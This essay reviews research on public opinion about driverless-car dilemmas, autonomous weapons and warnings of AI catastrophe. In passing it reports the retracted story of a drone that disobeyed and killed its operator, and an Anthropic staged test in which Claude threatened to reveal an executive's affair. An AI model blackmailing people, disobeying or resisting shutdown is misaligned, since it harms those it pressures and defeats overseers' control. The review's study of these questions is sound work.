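In their 2017 article on psychological roadblocks to driverless cars, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan named dilemmas as one of three obstacles, along with overreactions to crashes and the difficulty of understanding how the cars make decisions. They argued that manufacturers could cause public outrage if their cars protected passengers at all costs, but could scare customers away if the cars minimised casualties.

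The 2015 surveys fit the second half of this argument well, but the argument came from them, so they can't independently confirm it. Gill's finding that people want more protection in their own cars gives it some separate support. Martin and colleagues' retelling and the passengers who had no preference when several pedestrians were in danger suggest that the conflict is weaker than it first appeared.

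Shariff and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to let owners show off their virtue, as drivers of the Toyota Prius, a hybrid with a distinctive shape, show off their concern for the environment. Gill's unsuccessful attempt to make people's choices visible was based on this idea. The second was to talk about absolute rather than relative risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person's yearly chance of dying in a car is 100 in a million with a human driver, 20 in a million in a driverless car that protects its passengers, and 21 in a million in one that minimises casualties. Switching from driving to the casualty-minimising car would cut that person's risk by 79%. The ten-pedestrian scenario leaves out this reduction because it begins when the crash is already certain.

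Information about absolute risk could reasonably persuade someone who is deciding whether to give up driving, because it addresses the fear that the car is dangerous. It is less persuasive to someone choosing between the two driverless cars, who still has a selfish reason to prefer 20 to 21, so the social dilemma remains.

Opinion polls are inconclusive on whether the prediction came true. The share of Americans who feared riding in a driverless car barely changed, from the 78% cited in the 2017 article to nearly 75% in a 2019 survey cited by Gill, even though millions of people answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas in those years. But most Americans never visited the site, and there was a lot of other news about driverless cars in the same period, including real crashes.

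The growth of robotaxis is better evidence that dilemmas were not an insurmountable obstacle. Waymo would have little commercial reason to run so many driverless miles if hardly anyone were willing to ride. The service might have grown faster if nobody had heard of the trolley problem, but there is no way to observe that. Robotaxis also change the decision that the early surveys asked about, because a passenger hires the car for 20 minutes and has no say in its rule for dilemmas. Gill's renters wanted passengers put first, just as his buyers did, but he didn't ask whether they would refuse a ride in a car that followed a different rule.

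## Science fiction, "killer robots" and opinion on autonomous weapons

No study seems to have tested how a frightening story affects opinion of driverless cars by showing it to only some participants, but research on weapons has come closer. Some autonomous weapons already exist, such as Israel's Harpy, which detects enemy radar signals after launch and dives into their source. Campaigners who want to ban such weapons call them "killer robots", and supporters accuse the campaigners of scaring the public with ideas from films like *The Terminator*. If the accusation is right, governments have some reason to discount public opposition.

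Opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013), in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, found that about 55% of American adults were against them. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports a 2018 survey of 18,795 people, of whom only 22% were in favour. Opinion varied a lot by country. Americans opposed the weapons by 52% to 24%, while Indians supported them by 50% to 37%. Campaigners had commissioned the survey, and their coordinator, Mary Wareham, took it as a sign that the public expected governments to act, in Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019).

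Carpenter also found that people with military connections were more opposed to autonomous weapons than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. Troops presumably know more about weapons than most filmgoers, so their opposition is hard to attribute to films, although some may have been defending their own jobs.

### Reminding people of the films

Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science website. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of a list of Hollywood hits they had seen, including several films and television shows about killer robots. Half the participants answered these questions before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards.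 Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's attitudes.

Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had also found in an earlier test that the label made no difference, and people were just as willing to support the campaign when the question left "killer robots" out of its name. Carpenter concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

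The exception was people who had seen a lot of science fiction. They opposed the weapons more than other people did, especially if they had answered the film questions first. The difference between heavy viewers and everyone else is only a correlation, and people who already worry about machines may be more likely to enjoy films about dangerous ones. The effect of answering the film questions first is better evidence that films influence opinion, because the experiment varied the order of the questions. But this effect appeared only among the heaviest viewers, and results from a small part of a sample are more likely to be flukes.

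The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect on everyone else. With 500 people in each half and about 55% opposed, it had an 80% chance of detecting a change in opposition of about nine percentage points from the reminder. It would probably have missed a five-point change, which would be a very good result for a campaign.

A list of film titles is also a weak reminder for people who have known about murderous robots since childhood, and nobody can recruit a control group of Americans who have never come across the idea. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether campaigners can increase fear by mentioning killer robots than of whether decades of cinema created that fear. Few people mentioned science fiction when Young and Carpenter asked them to explain their views, but people don't always know where their fears come from.

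### How campaigners and audiences use science fiction

Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, studied the campaign through in-depth interviews with leading campaigners and observation at major events. These methods can show how activists use a film, but not whether it changes public opinion. Campaigners sometimes used film imagery. In 2014, Wareham published an article called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website, and another for Human Rights Watch called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

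Campaigners had a practical reason to use the term "killer robots" even if it frightened nobody. Carpenter thought it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign. A name that attracts journalists can put a subject on the political agenda without changing what readers think of it, and polls that measure only support and opposition would miss this effect.

Film imagery may also need an accompanying argument to change opinion. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describe an earlier experiment that paired pictures with different ways of presenting AI. Support for AI was lowest when people saw menacing pictures, such as Skynet, the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films, with text about AI getting out of control. It was highest when they saw friendly robots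 with text about social progress. Young and Carpenter's participants were reminded of films but given no such argument, which might be why most did not react.

Brewer and colleagues also surveyed the same Americans twice in 2020 to see whose support for AI had changed. Watching science fiction predicted a change only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news. Both studies were about AI in general, and people may think differently about weapons.

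Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students imagined bad futures easily, and *The Terminator* was often the first image. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures included better healthcare but little detail.

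The students mostly did not treat the films as predictions, although the availability heuristic suggests that futures so easy to picture should also seem likely. They did think that milder versions of the same problems might really happen, and this may be how fiction influences people. Someone who laughs at the idea of a robot army may still come away believing that machines tend to disobey. We can't tell from sixty interviews with students how common this is.

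Fiction can also change people's politics in ways that have little to do with fear of a technology. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not have the commonly expected effect of reducing trust in the political system.

### When the weapons are useful

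Polls about autonomous weapons usually give no reason for using them. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) used two survey experiments to test whether giving Americans a reason would reduce their opposition. Respondents were more likely to support developing the weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more likely to support using them when that would protect American troops.

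Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She argued that Horowitz had prompted people to think about usefulness and left out side effects and moral concerns. In her view, he had measured when people will set aside their moral concerns for practical reasons, "when invited to do so by an 'expert'", rather than what they believe is right.

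Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that simpler questions have their own bias. A pacifist who opposes every weapon will oppose autonomous ones too, and pollsters will count this as an objection to autonomy. He also thought many people have no settled opinion on the subject, so their answers to open questions may be unstable.

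Both criticisms seem fair, since a scenario with only benefits is no more neutral than one with only dangers. According to *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a Colgate Maroon-News report of a talk by Horowitz, people were more supportive when asked about costs and benefits than when asked about morality, even if they learned that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If so, some of the extra support came from how the question was framed rather than from any advantage of the weapons, which is close to what Carpenter suspected.

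Horowitz's results still show that much of the opposition is conditional. But protecting troops is a different benefit from sparing civilians, and people might accept a weapon out of military necessity while still believing it makes terrible mistakes. Researchers have to vary the weapon's error rate to find out whether people object because they expect mistakes.

### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

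For *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) had 999 Americans read a scenario in June 2022 about a UN-approved operation against Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group in Nigeria. The commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot chooses the target for one, and a computer program chooses it for the other. Either strike might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents.

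Each person read one of five randomly assigned versions. One gave no information about the risk of misidentifying civilians. In three others, the risk was the same for both drones, or modestly or much higher for the piloted drone. The fifth gave equal risks and added that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. Everyone then had to choose a drone.

With no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of choosing that drone in one group with the odds in another. These can be converted back into approximate percentages. The starting odds are 7 to 93, or 0.075, and stating that the risks were equal multiplied them by 2.011:

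0.075 × 2.011 ≈ 0.151, and 0.151 ÷ (1 + 0.151) ≈ 13%

| Stated risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 7% |
| Equal | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with a human pilot | about 61% |
| Much higher with a human pilot | about 66% |

Opposition falls when the machine is more accurate, and it falls a long way for a modest improvement. But about 87% of people who were told that the risks were equal still chose the human pilot, which suggests that they did not reject the autonomous drone only because they thought it more likely to kill civilians. The small rise in the share choosing the autonomous drone, from 7% to 13%, also disappeared in some of the researchers' checks, such as leaving out people who misremembered the stated risk.

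Participants may not have believed the figures. The question also makes their preferences look stronger than they were, because when two drones are equally safe, even a slight preference for a human pilot decides the answer. Anyone who answered "neither" had to choose one of the drones in a follow-up question. About half the sample seem to have had a real preference for a human pilot, but one weak enough to give up for somewhat fewer civilian deaths. The 7% therefore doesn't mean that 93% of Americans are firmly against autonomous weapons.

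About a third of respondents kept the human pilot even when the machine was much more accurate. If they had been weighing accuracy against some other concern, a larger advantage should have persuaded more of them, but the share choosing the machine rose from 61% to 66%, which was not a statistically significant increase. They may not have believed the figures, or they may have had an objection that greater accuracy would not remove.

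In a separate survey, 300 Americans read the version without risk information and estimated the risks themselves. On average, they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Both estimates look high compared with figures on US drone strikes, which suggest that about one in eight people killed is a civilian, though that is not quite the same measure. People who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it, but those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer a human pilot.

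### Responsibility and dignity

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that no one could fairly be held responsible if a machine killed the wrong people. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 57% said that legal accountability for civilian deaths would be harder to establish with an autonomous drone. But telling people that officers would be accountable did not make them significantly more willing to use one, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with more people. In the original experiment, only eight of the 216 people who read nothing about risk mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice.

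Maybe people don't care much about responsibility when they choose a weapon. Or maybe a sentence promising accountability isn't very reassuring, since armies can break such promises.

Another objection is that letting a machine decide to kill people violates their dignity. A month after the experiment, 836 participants answered questions about this, including whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". Those who scored higher on concern for dignity had been less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the link was not significant among people who had read that the drone was more accurate. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because agreeing that only humans should kill humans is close to stating a preference for the human pilot.

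Few people seem to think about the problem in terms of dignity. In the larger survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, while 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. Of eight possible reasons for choosing a drone, three predicted people's choice: accuracy, the chance of completing the mission, and whether they thought killing by computer was more or less ethical. That analysis included only about 160 people, but it suggests that the moral objection doesn't come only from beliefs about mistakes.

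The reasons people give also depend on how researchers ask. In a 2020 Ipsos poll cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66% of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", while 42% worried about technical failures. But when people chose the human pilot without any information about risk, most explained in their own words that they were concerned about the danger of mistakes. People seem to think more about who might be killed, and less about principles, when they have to picture a strike on a village than when they answer a general question.

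These results also hold outside the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a preregistered experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, although overall support was higher in China. The researchers also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, in case people are more willing to use autonomous weapons against terrorists. This made no significant difference, so the Boko Haram scenario probably did not inflate the earlier results.

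### The drone that killed its operator

All these drones follow their instructions but hit the wrong people, whereas Colonel Hamilton's 2023 story was about a drone that disobeyed and killed its operator. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which organised the conference where he told the story, included it in its summary of the event under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" News outlets took it for a real simulation until the US Air Force and Hamilton corrected them.

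Nobody appears to have measured how the story affected public opinion. It can't have created the aversion to autonomous drones, because Rosendorf and colleagues' participants had shown that aversion a year earlier. But the story could have strengthened it, and the correction may not have reversed that effect. In experiments published in 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire, one of which mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet. A later report said the closet had been empty. Many people remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

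A similar experiment on the drone story would be easy to run. Participants would read the original report, the report with its correction, or neither, and then choose between a piloted and an autonomous drone. It would help to ask about disobedience separately from accuracy, because a person could believe that a machine is better at telling insurgents from villagers and still worry that it would ignore an order to stop. That worry might explain why some people kept the human pilot whatever the error rate.

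### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of experts to recommend what to do. Rosendorf and colleagues wrote that the group had made no substantive progress, because some states wanted to explore the benefits of the technology while others were concerned about its human cost. The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

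Campaigners have therefore looked for other places to negotiate. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for a non-binding resolution to hold further consultations, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the group of experts was due to report to a review conference in November of that year. As of December 2026, no treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Meanwhile, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes how autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important part of the war in Ukraine.

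Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use public opposition as a legal argument. The Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience", and campaigners cite polls as evidence of what those dictates are. This is why Carpenter and Horowitz cared so much about the wording of survey questions. If people drop their objections when they hear that the weapons offer a military advantage, the polls are weaker evidence of a settled moral view.

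It is much harder to credit public fear with the talks themselves. Governments agreed to hold them the same year Carpenter published her survey, before there was much polling to respond to, and *Slaughterbots* appeared a year after they set up the group of experts. Fear has also not been enough to produce a treaty. More than half of Americans opposed the weapons in 2018, yet successive US governments have resisted a binding ban. Vivid language may have helped the campaign get the attention of journalists and diplomats, but there is no way to know how the talks would have gone without it, and states also had legal and military reasons to take part.

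Rosendorf and colleagues expect public support for a ban on autonomous weapons to weaken if the weapons turn out to be better than people at telling civilians from fighters. They advise campaigners to combine warnings about accidents with the argument that a machine should not decide to kill, because that argument would still apply if better technology prevented accidents.

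## Experiments with warnings of AI catastrophe

The story of the drone that killed its operator is a smaller version of one in which AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe. In several experiments, researchers warned some people of such a catastrophe and told others nothing, which is one of the comparisons missing from the research on cars.

### Catastrophe headlines and concern about present harms

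The largest of these projects tested a different complaint from the distortion claim. Critics say that stories about AI wiping out humanity make people worry too little about the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars thought that the usual stories about AI, both the miraculous and the apocalyptic, distract and mislead the public, but this was only their opinion of how the stories affect other people.

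*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 members of the public. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups.

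The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the effect was 0.28 points in the first experiment, or 7% of the scale's range, and 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range.

Hoes and Gilardi report two p-values for each result. The ordinary p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines really did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, including 24 for the third experiment, so a few were likely to pass by luck. If all 24 effects were zero and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 would be:

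1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

Adjusted p-values are larger to allow for this. The results on the five-point scale remained statistically significant after adjustment, with p-values of 0.00 (meaning below 0.005) and 0.01. The result on the ten-point scale did not, as its p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.25.

If catastrophe headlines distracted people, they should have lowered the ratings of present harms. Mostly they didn't.

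| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
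| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The only negative estimate is the effect on impact in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. It was probably due to chance, because the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement about present harms instead of only one, found a small difference in the opposite direction. Only one effect clearly remained significant after adjustment. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of ordinary harm as well, as we would expect if they were relying on a general bad feeling about the technology.

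Hoes and Gilardi first asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. They realised that the answers might mix up how probable an outcome is with how much it would matter, so from the second experiment on they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table therefore has three kinds of rating. The distortion claim is mainly about how likely people judge the outcomes to be.

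Unfortunately, their clearest result comes from the older question. The article plots how likely each group thought a catastrophe was, on average, but does not report how much the headlines changed those judgments. The averages do show that people in the third experiment thought catastrophes much less likely than present harms. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if some of the catastrophes involved human extinction. Perhaps people give anything serious a high rating, which leaves no room on a ten-point scale to rate extinction much higher.

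In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate about the two kinds of risk "shouldn't be 'either-or'". That seems right for individual opinion, since a person can give high ratings to both. But critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. The ratings can't test this version of the complaint, because participants didn't have to choose between the risks. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI regulation and willingness to sign a petition, but the article reports neither result, so it does not show whether the extra concern made people want action.

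### Fearful and hopeful articles

In another experiment, a researcher did ask about policy, and used whole articles. The researcher randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

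The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article rated the risk of an existential catastrophe 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who rated it 1 was a third of that in the control group. If the four groups were the same size, the fearful article led to about 20 more ratings of 7 in a group of 300.

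All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that hope works better than fear. The hopeful article did well partly because its readers found it more credible than the fearful one and were more inclined to think regulation would work, so cheerfulness alone doesn't explain its success. People who felt more fear were, if anything, more supportive of regulation. These results fit the research on health campaigns, where a threat persuades better when the message also offers a way to deal with it.

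Fear had a larger effect on support for a drastic policy. The researcher also described the debate over a six-month pause in some AI development and asked participants whether they would support one. The fearful article increased support the most, and people who felt hopeful were less supportive. This makes some sense, because a reader who expects ordinary regulation to succeed has less reason to support a pause.

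The explanations are less certain than the main effects. The study randomized which article people read but not how afraid they felt or how credible they found it, and someone who was already worried about AI might report more fear and also want more regulation. There was only one article for each emotion, so any other difference between the articles could have caused the results. The researcher also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

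An experiment in May 2024 produced larger effects. All 3,165 American participants read a one-sentence definition of AI, and everyone outside the control group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how good or bad AI's future effects would be in those areas and on people's quality of life. The article about risks lowered the average rating by 0.80 points, and the article about benefits raised it by 0.40. The article about risks also lowered support for the further development of AI by 0.67 points.

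By comparison, it had a small effect on views about policy, raising the importance that people gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. The article about benefits did not significantly lower that importance. A frightening article can evidently turn people against a technology without making them much keener on regulating it, although many of them may have wanted regulation already.

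Some of the 0.80 points may come from the design. The article covered nearly the same subjects as the questions, so readers had fresh arguments for each answer. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article, so its impatient members stayed in. If impatient people think differently about AI, this made the groups less comparable. An equally long article about extinction might not have as large an effect, because this one was mostly about things like surveillance and pupils who never learn to write.

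A one-sentence warning has much less effect. In the experiment with the pictures of Skynet, described in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, the negative text only mentioned that AI might end humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not. The pictures made little difference by themselves.

### One victim or many

None of these experiments varied vividness alone, but another tried to. Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several AI risks, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the size of the problem.

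Both versions increased people's concern. The stories about one victim increased it more, by a tiny but statistically significant 0.06 points (p = 0.016). Readers found these stories more vivid, which accounted for nearly all of the difference. Perceived controllability of the risk accounted for almost none of it, although control is central to research on dread. The result agrees with older reviews of persuasion research, which found that vivid wording is less persuasive than commonly believed.

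The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It described an invented future event, while the others came from news reports, so a story does not seem to need to be true to worry people. But it might have stood out because it involved a chemical weapon.

The statistical versions described how much harm a problem does, but not how likely it was to happen. A statement that a weapon could kill thousands, for example, gives no probability of that happening. A test of the distortion claim requires accurate crash figures or their equivalent, which these versions did not provide.

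### Videos, long readings and a public talk

Most studies with longer or more elaborate material have asked the same people for their opinion before and after seeing it. *Paper Summary*, a digest of research on warnings to the American and Dutch public, describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from AI, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than text.

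A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, found average increases of about four to eight percentage points, depending on the news item. A Fox News video had about the same effect as an item from *The Economist*, and roughly twice the effect of a Fox News article. This is some evidence that format can matter as much as outlet, though a video and an article also differ in content.

These numbers are easier to interpret than points on a rating scale, but the method is weaker. Someone who gives an estimate, reads a warning and then answers the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers expect the answer to move. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the procedure.

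Besides its main experiment on wording, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a test in which 97 people received a much longer reading, a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on a staged test in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The researchers kept only participants who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the reading.

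Afterwards, participants had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor for this change was about 147,000, meaning the results were that many times more probable if opinion had changed than if it had not. A large Bayes factor indicates strong evidence of a change, but the change itself can be small. Participants also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, with a Bayes factor of 37. They did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers, so the packet did not make them expect more of AI in every way.

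The result about safety testing is less secure than its Bayes factor suggests, because the researchers asked different questions before and after people read the packets. The same problem affects the most relevant result, on losing control of AI, for which the evidence was inconclusive. Before reading, people said whether they agreed with mild statements, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they were asked about stronger ones, such as that humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off. Average agreement fell by 0.14 points among readers of the Doomsday packet and by 0.29 to 0.75 points among people who read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, presumably because the second set of statements was harder to accept. Compared with those groups, the Doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control. The researchers tested only the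 change within the Doomsday group, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

In the main experiment, by contrast, 718 participants read neutral articles about AI. Some articles described the software in human terms, as thinking or deciding, and others did not. The wording made little or no difference to participants' opinions. A text's claims about AI seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms, much as the label "killer robots" made no difference to opinion about weapons.

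In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares their estimates.

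The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which can happen when only a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change theirs.

| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
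| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The people who knew least changed their estimates most, and became more alarmed. The talk may have given them arguments they hadn't heard, or newcomers may be easier to sway with bad arguments, and the data fit both explanations. Estimates fell among the experts, but there were only two of them. Confidence rose along with the estimates after the hour-long event, most of all among people who had heard only a little about the subject before.

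These results are weak evidence about the wider public. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend, may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and was already far more worried than most people. The speaker, who was trying to persuade the audience, was also one of the two researchers. About half of the 180 or so attendees did not complete both surveys. Still, the six-point rise is close to the average in the surveys with articles and videos, even though this audience started out nearly four times as pessimistic.

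### Messages written to mobilise people

Campaigners want to know which warnings will make people act, and raising someone's estimate of a risk may not be enough. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling, in which each person answered 15 questions by choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. A message that people pick as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero.

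Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. All three messages about children did well, so that theme's ranking is less likely to depend on the wording of one message. By contrast, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health average. With only three messages per theme, small differences between themes don't mean much.

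Trippenbach and colleagues say they want to mobilise the public. They consider extinction a real danger and hope that laws passed to protect jobs or children will also help to prevent a catastrophe. They therefore had no obvious motive to find that messages about extinction perform poorly, although they had already argued that such messages fail. But they were looking for persuasive messages, and a message can test well whether or not it is accurate.

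The method also only ranks messages against each other. One theme would have come last whether all 18 or none would have driven people to write to their representatives. With no control group and no option to reject all four messages, the test can't show that warnings of extinction have no effect. So it doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose headlines about extinction slightly raised concern. Both studies suggest that people take present harms more seriously.

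To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers unrelated to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this in the case of AI. The first explanation looks doubtful, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did better than existential risk. In the focus groups, people who discussed children also kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. Personal relevance fits the results better, since most people have a job or know a child but have no experience of extinction.

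### How long the effect lasts and whether it is a mistake

These experiments measured nearly everything within minutes of the warning. *Paper Summary* did not test how long its effects lasted, but it mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that holds here, the average rise of 6.8 percentage points in the estimated chance of extinction would shrink to about 3.4. Outside a survey, people also come across enthusiastic articles about AI, which have the opposite effect. But they may also see frightening headlines every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated warnings add up or people get used to them.

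None of the studies gave any group an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, either with a warning or in place of one. The closest is an experiment on jobs by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they told three groups that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People given the earlier dates were slightly more worried, but not significantly more alarmed, and their views on government safety nets did not change significantly. Menon concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn". A bare number may move people even less than a story does, but this experiment tested dates rather than probabilities, and concerned job loss rather than extinction.

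The 2023 survey of AI researchers is one possible benchmark for judging whether the people who became more worried were making a mistake. Averages are the fairer comparison here. The researchers' average estimate was 16.2%, while participants in the ten surveys gave an average of 13.5% before they saw any warning. By this measure, the public started about three points too low and finished about four points too high. Some researchers gave very high numbers, which raised their average well above their median of 5%. Compared with that median, the public's estimates were already too high, and the warnings made the error worse.

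The test that is missing for cars would avoid some of this difficulty if it used AI researchers' estimates of the risk in place of crash figures. One group would get the estimates alone, and another would get the estimates and a frightening story. The story would distort opinion to the extent that the second group ended up further from the researchers' estimates than the first. The estimates might well reduce alarm in an audience like the one at Harvard, whose average estimate was 50% before the talk began. They could also raise alarm, because someone who had always thought extinction from AI was impossible would learn that half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more.

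## Real accidents and AI incidents compared with hypotheticals

Most of those warnings were about catastrophes that have not happened. Real events might change more minds, because a death with a date and a place is harder to dismiss as far-fetched. They probably should, because unlike invented events, they are some evidence of how often such things happen. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to hear about a real fatal crash on the news, so they have to rely on invented accidents written to resemble real ones, and on polls from before and after real accidents.

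### Blame for the same accident

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (2023), Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues asked 206 people in the UK to imagine riding in a vehicle when something went wrong, such as a child running out from between parked cars. Half read that an experienced driver with an impeccable safety record was driving, and half read that an advanced autonomous system with an equally impeccable record was. The text was otherwise identical. Everyone read six scenarios with three endings each: a near miss, a collision without injuries and a collision that hurt someone. They rated how much they blamed the driver or system and how much they trusted it to drive safely in future.

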